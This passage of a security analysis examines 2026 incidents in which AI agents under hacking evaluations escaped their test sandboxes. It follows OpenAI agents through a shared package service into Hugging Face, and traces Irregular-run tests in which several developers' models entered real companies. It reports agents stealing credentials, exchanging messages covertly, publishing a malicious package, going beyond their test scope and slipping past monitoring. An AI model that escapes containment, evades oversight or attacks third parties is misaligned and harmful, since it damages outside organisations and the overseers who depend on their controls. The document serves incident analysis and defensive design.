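Asset owners will rarely know whether this month's model follows instructions written in tickets. They need a small central group to maintain the joined graph, test new models and show each owner the paths that end at their asset. The existing teams would still make the repairs. A company with one or two agents could give the central work to a security architect, while one with forty would probably need full-time staff. This combination looks better than any of the three arrangements alone, but that judgement is based on how paths work, not on a comparison of companies that have tried each arrangement.

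Each agent also needs an owner when staff change. The TechRadar article warns of agents that still use the access of someone who left months earlier. When an agent's owner leaves, the company could suspend its access until someone else takes responsibility for the agent. The suspension would at least show whether anyone still needs it.

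## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed them. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and both companies concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face to find the answers. Their path crossed systems run by OpenAI, a customer of a cloud service and Hugging Face, and depended on flaws in software made by a fourth company, JFrog. OpenAI staff had noticed related activity three times before the agents reached Hugging Face, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

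### The boundaries the agents crossed

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in a sandbox without direct access to the internet. Some tasks need extra software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, to supply packages from public collections. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from carrying out attacks, because the test is meant to measure everything a model can do.

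Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. The 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed once they began exchanging messages through the package service. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join these exchanges when they had longer to work on a task.

| Date | Boundary crossed | Kind of weakness | Who ran the system on the far side |
|---|---|---|---|
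| 8 July | Test sandbox to package service | A shared service that every agent could reach and write to | OpenAI, using JFrog's software |
| 8–9 July | Package service to the internet | Software flaws that nobody had known about | – |
| 9 July | Internet to an application on Modal, a cloud computing service | An exploitable application that asked for no login | One of Modal's customers |
| 10 July | Internet to Hugging Face users' accounts | Credentials exposed in a public dataset | Hugging Face |
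| 11 July | Users' accounts to Hugging Face's dataset processing | Software that let an uploaded dataset read files and run code | Hugging Face |
| 11–12 July | One processing machine to several clusters (groups of machines managed together) | Permissions and credentials within that machine's reach | Hugging Face |
| 12–13 July | Clusters to the internal network and source code | Stored credentials that also worked elsewhere | Hugging Face |

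Only two of these seven steps, at the package service and in dataset processing, relied mainly on unknown software flaws. The weaknesses in the other five resemble the over-broad account and the loose outbound rule in the support assistant's path. Mandiant's testers had likewise found that basic weaknesses were often the most pressing.

Several companies controlled only part of a step in the attack. JFrog could fix Artifactory but did not run OpenAI's copy. A Modal customer's application was open to strangers, but Modal says the agents did not compromise the platform it ran on. The agents also used a previously leaked password or key to store files in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". An attack path can evidently pass through a company whose systems are working as intended.

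The table also simplifies the sequence of the attack. The agents relayed some requests through the package service and others through the application on Modal, so closing that application would not necessarily have stopped them. An attack graph would show both routes.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's report contains enough dates to reconstruct what its staff knew at each point.

| Date | Who saw it | How they read it | What they did |
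|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the message exchange, and there was forbidden internet access | The report mentions no action |
| 27 June, a Saturday | Responders, after an alert about a port sweep (a search for machines that accept connections) | An evaluation was using the package service to exchange messages and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
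| 5 July, a Sunday | Incident responders, after the package service had failed | Somebody or something had taken over the service with administrator rights | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff who had learned of Hugging Face's breach | A supplier's breach that might affect OpenAI's data | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
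| 19 July, a Sunday | Responders, after an alert about unusual use of accounts | Unexpected behaviour in an evaluation, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders who found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | Probably the breach that Hugging Face had disclosed | Told Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation and removed accounts the agents had created |

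The entry for May has the least detail. OpenAI does not say which team observed the activity, whether that team considered it a security matter, or whom they told. The activity came from training runs, not ExploitGym, so the people who investigated the later alert may have had no reason to look for it.

When the decision of 27 June was made, the responders knew that the agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, which the sandboxes were supposed to prevent. The decision would be easier to understand if they had seen only the alert, because an evaluation of hacking skill will produce port sweeps. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons, but they may have thought that all of this was still taking place inside a test.

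They did not know that agents had obtained administrator rights over the package service the previous evening. Nobody found out for about nine days, until the agents' heavy use of the service made it fail late on 4 July and responders noticed strange accounts and settings while restoring it.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI made the repairs one would expect from a competent team. It removed the login that all the agents had shared, blocked the flaws it had found, limited the requests agents could send, and reported a vulnerability to JFrog. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Just under 47 hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, agents used the rebuilt service to reach the internet again, and they soon found a new way to exchange messages.

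OpenAI says that the message exchange and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July, although responders had identified the exchange on 27 June. The information was lost within one security function, between the on-call responders and the leaders, so a company could map every cross-team step correctly and still have this problem.

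### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face processes datasets that its users upload, for example to show a preview of the first rows. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a malicious dataset exploited this processing to run code on one machine. From there the attacker gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials and moved into several clusters over a weekend. The company did not yet know who was running the AI agents behind the attack or which model they used.

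According to OpenAI's timestamps, the agents first made a Hugging Face machine disclose its settings at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and first ran a command there at 16:07, eleven and a half hours later. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrative control in several clusters. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and later corrected its description of how long the attack had lasted. The recovered activity covers about four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face.

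Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay, shows 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily figures: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The busiest day averaged more than five actions a minute.

According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of the agents' actions failed, and that it believes agents let an attacker test more paths and replace a failed one faster. The agents worked "at machine speed" in the sense that they tried things very quickly, but they still needed most of a day to get from their first stolen settings to control of the clusters. The invented attack on the support assistant was over in four minutes, too fast for any human to respond. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a person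 who responded within an hour or two could have prevented most of the damage, provided that an alert came when the settings leaked.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and says that the compromise came to light when this system connected several signals. Its later repairs include closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines, restricting what can run on its clusters and making sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". Hugging Face does not say in its disclosure that an alert had waited over the weekend, although the agents entered on a Saturday and lost access on a Monday. All three of OpenAI's alerts also fell on a weekend, when the agents keep working.

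Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules look for the types of behaviour seen in the intrusion. This is plausible for the later steps, since defenders are familiar with credential theft and movement between clusters. But Elastic matched its rules to the attack after learning how it unfolded. A detection team would have had to pick out the same alerts among many harmless ones, and the match doesn't show how quickly the team would have done so.

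### Rebuilding the path from two sets of logs

Hugging Face could reconstruct much of the path because the agents had left records outside its systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying it recovered the actions from the agents' logs on the outside code sandbox. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* says that Hugging Face also used its own logs. With only its own records, a company would have seen requests arriving and accounts behaving oddly, but not what the agents tried before and between those events.

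Investigators first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial language models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It says that this took hours instead of days and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident. This takes little work, since the team only has to choose a model, check that it runs and try it on an old log.

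The figure of about 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, so the true number may be higher. It is also a poor measure of severity, because an agent that tried and failed a thousand times to get into one system would add a thousand actions to the count without doing any harm.

The two companies connected their investigations by accident. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data. On 20 July it called again because its responders had found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and wanted them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

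It isn't clear whether they had noticed the server's name by 17 July. If they had noticed and mentioned it, OpenAI might have recognised its own machine three days earlier. Companies have methods for sharing attackers' addresses that are designed for this kind of exchange, but a telephone call would also have worked. Recognising the machine earlier would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the agents had lost their access on 13 July, but it could have spared OpenAI the events of 19 July.

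On that Sunday, OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own cloud systems. At 15:59 they gained full control of a server. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. Nobody had connected the alert to a breach at another company, but the delay did harm even without that connection. Agents from a different model had also found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator rights. Ending one run would therefore not have removed what its agents had left behind for later ones to use.

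### Would a joined graph have changed the decisions?

A fair answer has to leave out what investigators learned afterwards, because a joined graph could have contained only facts that somebody knew at the time, plus any connections marked as unconfirmed.

| Fact | On 27 June | On 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent could reach the package service, which fetched from outside | Known, by design | Known |
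| Agents were exchanging messages through it | Known to responders, and to an internal team since about 26 May | Not apparent to the leaders of detection and response |
| Agents had reached the internet | Known to an internal team | OpenAI does not say who else had learned of it |
| Agents could take over the service | True since the day before, but unknown | Known since 5 July |
| The service had further flaws | Unknown | Unknown |
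| Hugging Face users' credentials lay in a public dataset | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have looked | The same |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing had exploitable flaws | Unknown at OpenAI | Unknown at OpenAI |

On 27 June, the graph would have helped mainly by linking the port sweep to the observation from May that agents had already got out to the internet. On its own, a port sweep from a test of hacking skill looks harmless. With the May record beside it, the route from sandbox to package service to internet would have been a confirmed path, and an on-call analyst could have seen that the sweep was not confined to the test.

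It is doubtful that the analyst would then have stopped the evaluation. The responders already knew that the agents were using the package service as a route into the network, and the advice was still to let them continue. A diagram showing the same thing might not have been more persuasive. The on-call staff seem to have had no rule requiring them to stop the test or escalate when an agent crossed a boundary, whatever the test's purpose. The graph would have helped most alongside such a rule.

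The case for 7 July is stronger. By then OpenAI had proof that agents could take over the package service. Its repairs blocked the known flaws, but the agents could still reach the service and the service could still reach the internet. Redrawing the graph after the repairs would have shown the same path, blocked only by restrictions enforced by software that agents had just defeated.

The outbound network rule had little effect on that path. On 9 July it refused an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, exactly as intended, and the agent went through the package service instead. Some invented figures show why a better rule would not have helped. Suppose the agents have a 1% chance of getting past the rule and a 20% chance of getting through the package service, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one route works is

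1 − (0.99 × 0.80) = 20.8%

Halving the rule's failure rate to 0.5% lowers this only to 20.4%. Cutting the package service off from the internet lowers it to 1%.

OpenAI could have done this by loading the packages in advance and running the service without an outside connection. Some evaluations would have lacked a package they needed, and somebody would have had to maintain the collection. OpenAI blocked the agents' access to the service on 20 July and later removed the service from that environment. This shows that the measure was possible in an emergency, but not how much it would have disrupted research under normal conditions.

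No attack graph could have listed the specific flaws beforehand. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to JFrog's release notes, which credit OpenAI with finding eight separate vulnerabilities in Artifactory. Before the incident, a scanner that checks software against a list of known flaws would have missed all eight. The graph could only have included a general assumption that a skilled enough agent might break into the service.

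Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI should have made this assumption. A security engineer, he calls the shared service bad design and the incident a failure of security operations. Designers of browsers and other sandboxes have long assumed that attackers will eventually get out, and plan for it. His article appeared after OpenAI's report, when the weak point was obvious. But the principle is older than the incident, and OpenAI was running models that were trained to find flaws and had their safeguards off.

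Every large company has dozens of shared services, so a graph that treats them all as breakable will connect everything to everything and be useless for deciding what to repair. OpenAI could have treated only the services that the agents in hacking tests could reach as breakable. That short list would have included the package service. An ordinary company could do the same for services that an agent can reach after reading text written by strangers.

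OpenAI's graph would also have ended at the internet. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agents would use an open application on Modal or a dataset preview at Hugging Face. But OpenAI didn't need to know the rest of the path to protect those companies.

Hugging Face could have mapped its own part of the attack path in advance. Outsiders can upload datasets, and the machine that processes them holds credentials for other internal systems. An analyst who assumed that a malicious dataset might one day take over that machine could have traced what the attacker would be able to reach next. As with the package service, the permissions were known even though the exact flaw was not.

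The attackers had one advantage that no graph of machines and accounts would have shown. OpenAI says the research agents that found the new way to communicate on 8 July came from a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier period of messages and internet access. Revoking credentials removed the agents' access but not what the model had learned from having it. The old assumption that attackers keep whatever they gain can fail for AI agents when their memory is wiped, but it can still hold for habits they learned in training.

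### Controls that fail separately

One of the two lessons OpenAI draws about the division of work is that each security objective needs several independent controls, spread over prevention, detection and mitigation. Drawing on its recent experience, OpenAI warns that attackers may combine weaknesses that seem minor when assessed separately, and that gaps can arise from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. This is almost word for word the argument for attack graphs.

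The difficult part is making the controls independent. The sandbox and the network rule were separate controls, but both left the package service as a way out. OpenAI's new design puts one layer of network isolation around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster, and doesn't allow any workload to change its own limits. The company also plans to have its own models attack these environments regularly. A joined graph would be a useful check on such a design, because two controls are not independent if one compromised service gets an attacker past both.

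The other lesson is that OpenAI should centralise its incident response. Its report says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security, and that several specialist teams may have to work together to recognise it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to forbidden methods on hard tasks. A network specialist could repair the package service on 5 July without knowing that the model had been practising since May, whereas a specialist in model behaviour might have asked mainly about that practice.

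The plan has four parts:

- triggers for escalation, graded by severity, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents
- a procedure for passing on what automatic monitors or employees notice
- a list of the teams that must take part in each response
- clear authority to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify others and approve a restart

Both kinds of behaviour named in the triggers were known on 27 June. Under the plan, the responders would have had to escalate, and someone with the authority to approve a restart would have made the 7 July decision. That person might still have chosen to resume, but would have been expected to know about the message exchange.

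A new system monitors the models' written reasoning and actions. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects the staff on call to pause the activity, rather than let it continue, if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was not false, so this rule would have stopped the evaluation if it had covered alerts from ordinary security tools, but OpenAI describes it only for the new monitors. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

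OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be right, but OpenAI tested the claim on an attack it had already studied, and it gives no rate of false alarms. If false alarms interrupted half of all evaluations, the 30-minute rule would not last long. The claim also covers only the alert, not the response to it, and the evaluation of 19 July ran for five and a half hours after an alert.

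OpenAI was slow to stop all work with the family of research models involved, even with the whole company taking part. It reported on 23 July that it had done so, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. It now wants a tool that can find and halt evaluations by type of agent or task. Such a tool needs an accurate inventory, and the overlooked version suggests that OpenAI did not have one in July.

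### Whose account it is

The most detailed accounts come from companies with interests to protect. OpenAI ran the agents, Hugging Face was breached and JFrog made the vulnerable software. All three have published embarrassing details, which counts in their favour, but each chose what to include. For example, only OpenAI knows the reasons for the advice of 27 June.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, conducted the main outside review. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that a small team spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated. Breached.company, a less established source, adds that they took no payment. The reviewers investigated how the agents behaved, not how OpenAI's staff decided what to do about them.

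Other outsiders have studied traces that the agents left in public. SC Media's report covers 510 files from two public stores, uploaded in under nine hours, or about 8% of the campaign. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, from late September, also relies on public information and reports behaviour that the companies had not described. Both groups can check what the agents did, but they can't check what the defenders knew because they couldn't see OpenAI's internal alerts.

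Breached.company says that the four main accounts corroborate each other. They agree on the course of the attack but perhaps not on every time. Dubach, following Hugging Face, puts the first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first confirmed control of the application on Modal at 11:34. If both mean the same sandbox, the records differ by seven and a half hours, perhaps because one company recovered an earlier log. The difference hardly changes the account of the attack, but a team calculating how long each step took would get quite different answers depending on which record it used.

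In the largest development since October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, and Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report citing NBC News, says the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 such incidents to investigators but made only 27 public.

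These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responds that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and he points to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. The word "foreseeable" also covers two claims. OpenAI could have foreseen, after 5 July at the latest, that agents might escape through the package service. It is much harder to argue that anyone could have foreseen the particular flaws or that the agents would end up at Hugging Face.

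If the case goes forward, it may reveal details missing from every published account, such as what the internal team did with its observation in May and who approved the restart on 7 July.

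## Incidents between developers, contractors and suppliers

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI staff had seen the agents' early steps but did not connect them. In another group of incidents, which came to light the same summer, the gap in knowledge was between companies. AI developers had hired Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv, to measure how well their new models could hack. Every company said the models were not supposed to have internet access, but they did, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations.

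### Two explanations for an open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated company's machines and retrieve hidden information. Irregular built the simulated company and its network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company ran its Claude models without their usual safeguards against misuse, to measure what they could do. In the prompt, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access.

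Anthropic attributes the open connection both to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A check against an agreed design would have found a misconfiguration, but if the two companies had different designs in mind, each could have checked the machine against its own and found nothing wrong. There is some evidence that their designs differed. According to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, a person familiar with the matter said that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* defends controlled internet access as sometimes necessary for realism and promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers.

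Anthropic's models entered three organisations. In the first case, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that a security company's scanner ran. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

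Irregular says that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different one. The disagreement affects the choice of fix. Irregular's account is mostly about the unlucky name, and one of its remedies is to recheck invented names before each run. That would have blocked only the first path, whereas closing the open connection would have blocked all three, since they all passed through it.

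The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that a shared cause does not make several intrusions one incident. He is right from the responders' point of view, because an engineer at Irregular has one connection to close, while each affected organisation has to replace its own credentials and perhaps tell its own customers.

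### Who noticed and who told the victims

Nobody noticed the intrusions while they were happening. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic responded on 23 July by stopping all cyber evaluations and starting a review of 141,006 of its own test runs. It had identified its three incidents by 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. This led Irregular to tell OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also got out of Irregular's environment.

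| Developer | How it found out | Who told the affected organisations | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | Anthropic, from 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | OpenAI confirms that they were told, but not by whom | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July | Irregular says that affected parties were told | 5 August |
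| Google | Irregular told it in late July | Google's security team | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Google's three took place in May and were found roughly two to three months later. Anthropic says that the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. Irregular's post addresses whether anyone told the victims, but gives no dates or names. The Record criticised the post for omitting this, and Irregular may have edited it since.

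Both Anthropic and Irregular could have been watching. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that its security work had missed "third-party evaluations above all", and that it generally had a program review only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's incidents involved six runs. If the company had reviewed a random 10% of transcripts (an invented figure), the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

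1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

and the chance of including the single run that published the malicious package would have been 10%. The reviewing program would then still have had to recognise what it was reading.

Irregular says the intrusions are hard to recognise because transcripts of hacking tests are full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do. The firm says the intrusions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of exchanges. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, reviewers would face about 100 false alarms for each real case.

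This excuse works for the transcripts but not for the network records. In a test meant to be sealed, any connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the model is trying to do, and a simple rule is enough to detect it. Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reading them. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered.

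### Blame and responsibility

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving its Muse Spark model internet access, according to the CNN report that Willison (2026) quotes. Irregular accepted that the environment was at fault. Its spokesperson, quoted in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, called the case the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic, unlike Meta, said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

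Meta's statement is correct about who configured the machine. But before handing over a model, a developer can check whether the test machine has internet access by having it request any public web page. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta rather than its contractor, and questioned Meta's containment, detection and rules for authorising reduced safeguards. A contract can make the tester responsible for the network settings, but the developer still chooses to run a model without safeguards, and the two decisions are dangerous only in combination.

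At first, Google said the least about its incidents. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the three intrusions by Gemini required public disclosure. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. In one case, Gemini guessed a password at a real company that shared the fictional target's name. In the other two, it found other companies' credentials in public collections and used them. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, says in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* that the model stopped in all three cases. Google notified the authorities.

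Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July. Its post says that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly. When The Record covered the post, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had come forward. A reader of the post would therefore have assumed that these were all the affected developers, but Google had not yet come forward.

### From a software package to stolen credentials

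The second Anthropic incident was a software supply-chain attack, and its path ran through more organisations than those of the other incidents. It began with a document in the simulated company that contained instructions for new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. No such package existed, and Claude Mythos 5 published one under that name, expecting the simulated company's machines to install it.

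| Step | Who could have seen it | What they would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated document names a package that does not exist | Irregular | A gap in its own scenario |
| The model opens accounts at outside services | Anthropic and Irregular | Attempts to use the internet in a test without internet access |
| | The outside services | New accounts, much like any others |
| The model publishes the package | PyPI | A malicious upload, which its security systems removed after about an hour |
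| 15 real systems install and run the package | The owners of those systems | A new package running on their machines |
| The package sends out a security company's credentials | The security company | An outbound transfer from its scanner |
| The model uses the credentials to enter more of the company's systems | The security company | Logins with valid credentials from an unfamiliar place |

PyPI's automatic removal of the package was the first defence to work on the attack path. It limited the damage but could not undo the 15 installations. It also gave the registry's staff no obvious reason to contact an AI developer, since people upload malicious packages too. Anthropic, by contrast, had a transcript of the model's whole plan, including a remark early in the run that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but nobody read it in time.

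The security company's weakness resembles the one at Hugging Face. Its scanner was meant to run untrusted packages, yet it could reach credentials that gave access to other systems. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Like Hugging Face, the company could have mapped this part of the attack path in advance without knowing that Irregular existed.

Mapping would have been harder for Anthropic and Irregular. A joined graph made from their documents would have shown no path, because both mistakenly believed that the environment was sealed. The connection would have appeared only if the graph had included the machine's live settings or the results of testing them.

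### A connection that the tester meant to leave open

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same week, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could fetch their own tools. OpenAI (2026) says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI counted 19 events outside the permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's model.

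In one of the two cases, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub credential that the other developer's agent had left in public view. The attack path therefore began with one company's model and continued with another's. Neither developer's transcripts would have contained the whole path, but AISI was testing both models and could connect the two parts.

AISI's security team noticed the unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August. By contrast, the faults in Irregular's supposedly sealed environment lasted for months. The comparison suggests that people who know a connection is open are more likely to watch it. However, two cases can't prove that monitoring made the difference, since AISI's agents may simply have been easier to detect.

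| Case | Step between organisations | What each side assumed | First signal | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | Test machine to real companies | Anthropic: the test has no internet access. Irregular: the invented name belongs to nobody | Anthropic's review of its transcripts | Testers must verify isolation before each evaluation and monitor runs live |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google with Irregular | The same | Developers: the model cannot get online. Irregular: the same | Irregular's notice in late July | Irregular rechecks names and reviews more runs by hand; OpenAI is reviewing its rules for outside tests |
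| The malicious package | Public registry to a company's scanner | Anthropic and Irregular: nothing in the test can reach a public registry. Security company: packages are safe to install | PyPI's automatic removal | Anthropic gave PyPI's staff the details of the attack |
| AISI | Test network to public services | AISI: agents will use the internet for tools | Alert about data transfers | OpenAI plans agreed rules on internet access, monitoring and when to stop |

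Anthropic published the most specific changes. It now asks outside testers to keep cyber evaluations offline by default and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs. Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it can't. Prompts should give orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The second wording becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, and the model may then treat real machines as part of the test.

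Irregular's changes are harder to check. Woodward points out that the firm's post has no dates, no names of the people responsible for the repairs and no criteria an outsider could use to judge them. The firm has also promised a white paper on safe testing.

### How these cases became public

These reports establish that a gap between a developer and its contractor led to real intrusions. The companies agree on the main facts, and some of their admissions are against their interest. The reports don't establish how common such gaps are. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, but that figure depends on how many of the runs took place in an environment that was open by mistake. A company planning its own tests would want to know how many test environments have this fault, and no developer has published that. Casar also asked which period, models and kinds of test the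 141,006 runs cover, and whether Anthropic could say there were no other incidents. He considers both questions unanswered.

The known cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic found its incidents after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and three other developers learned of theirs because Anthropic had looked. Google's became public through a newspaper. An intrusion through a contractor that none of these companies used could easily have gone unnoticed. In TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions by four developers' agents between July and October. By his own tally, the true number is more than 80. He has an interest in the subject, but even a much smaller gap would make the disclosed cases an unreliable guide to the rest.

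His article responds to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. They include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, which might have shortened some of these delays. The executive objects that the document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, while none of the victims he lists was doing either when the agents arrived. He advises potential victims to rely on logs from the systems an agent enters, because the developer keeps the agent's own record.

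The reports can't show whether better modelling would have prevented the intrusions. Anthropic says careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner. This is very likely true, but the company wrote it after it knew which route to check. A fairer test would compare developers that verify their contractors' environments with those that don't, and count the faults each group finds before a model does.
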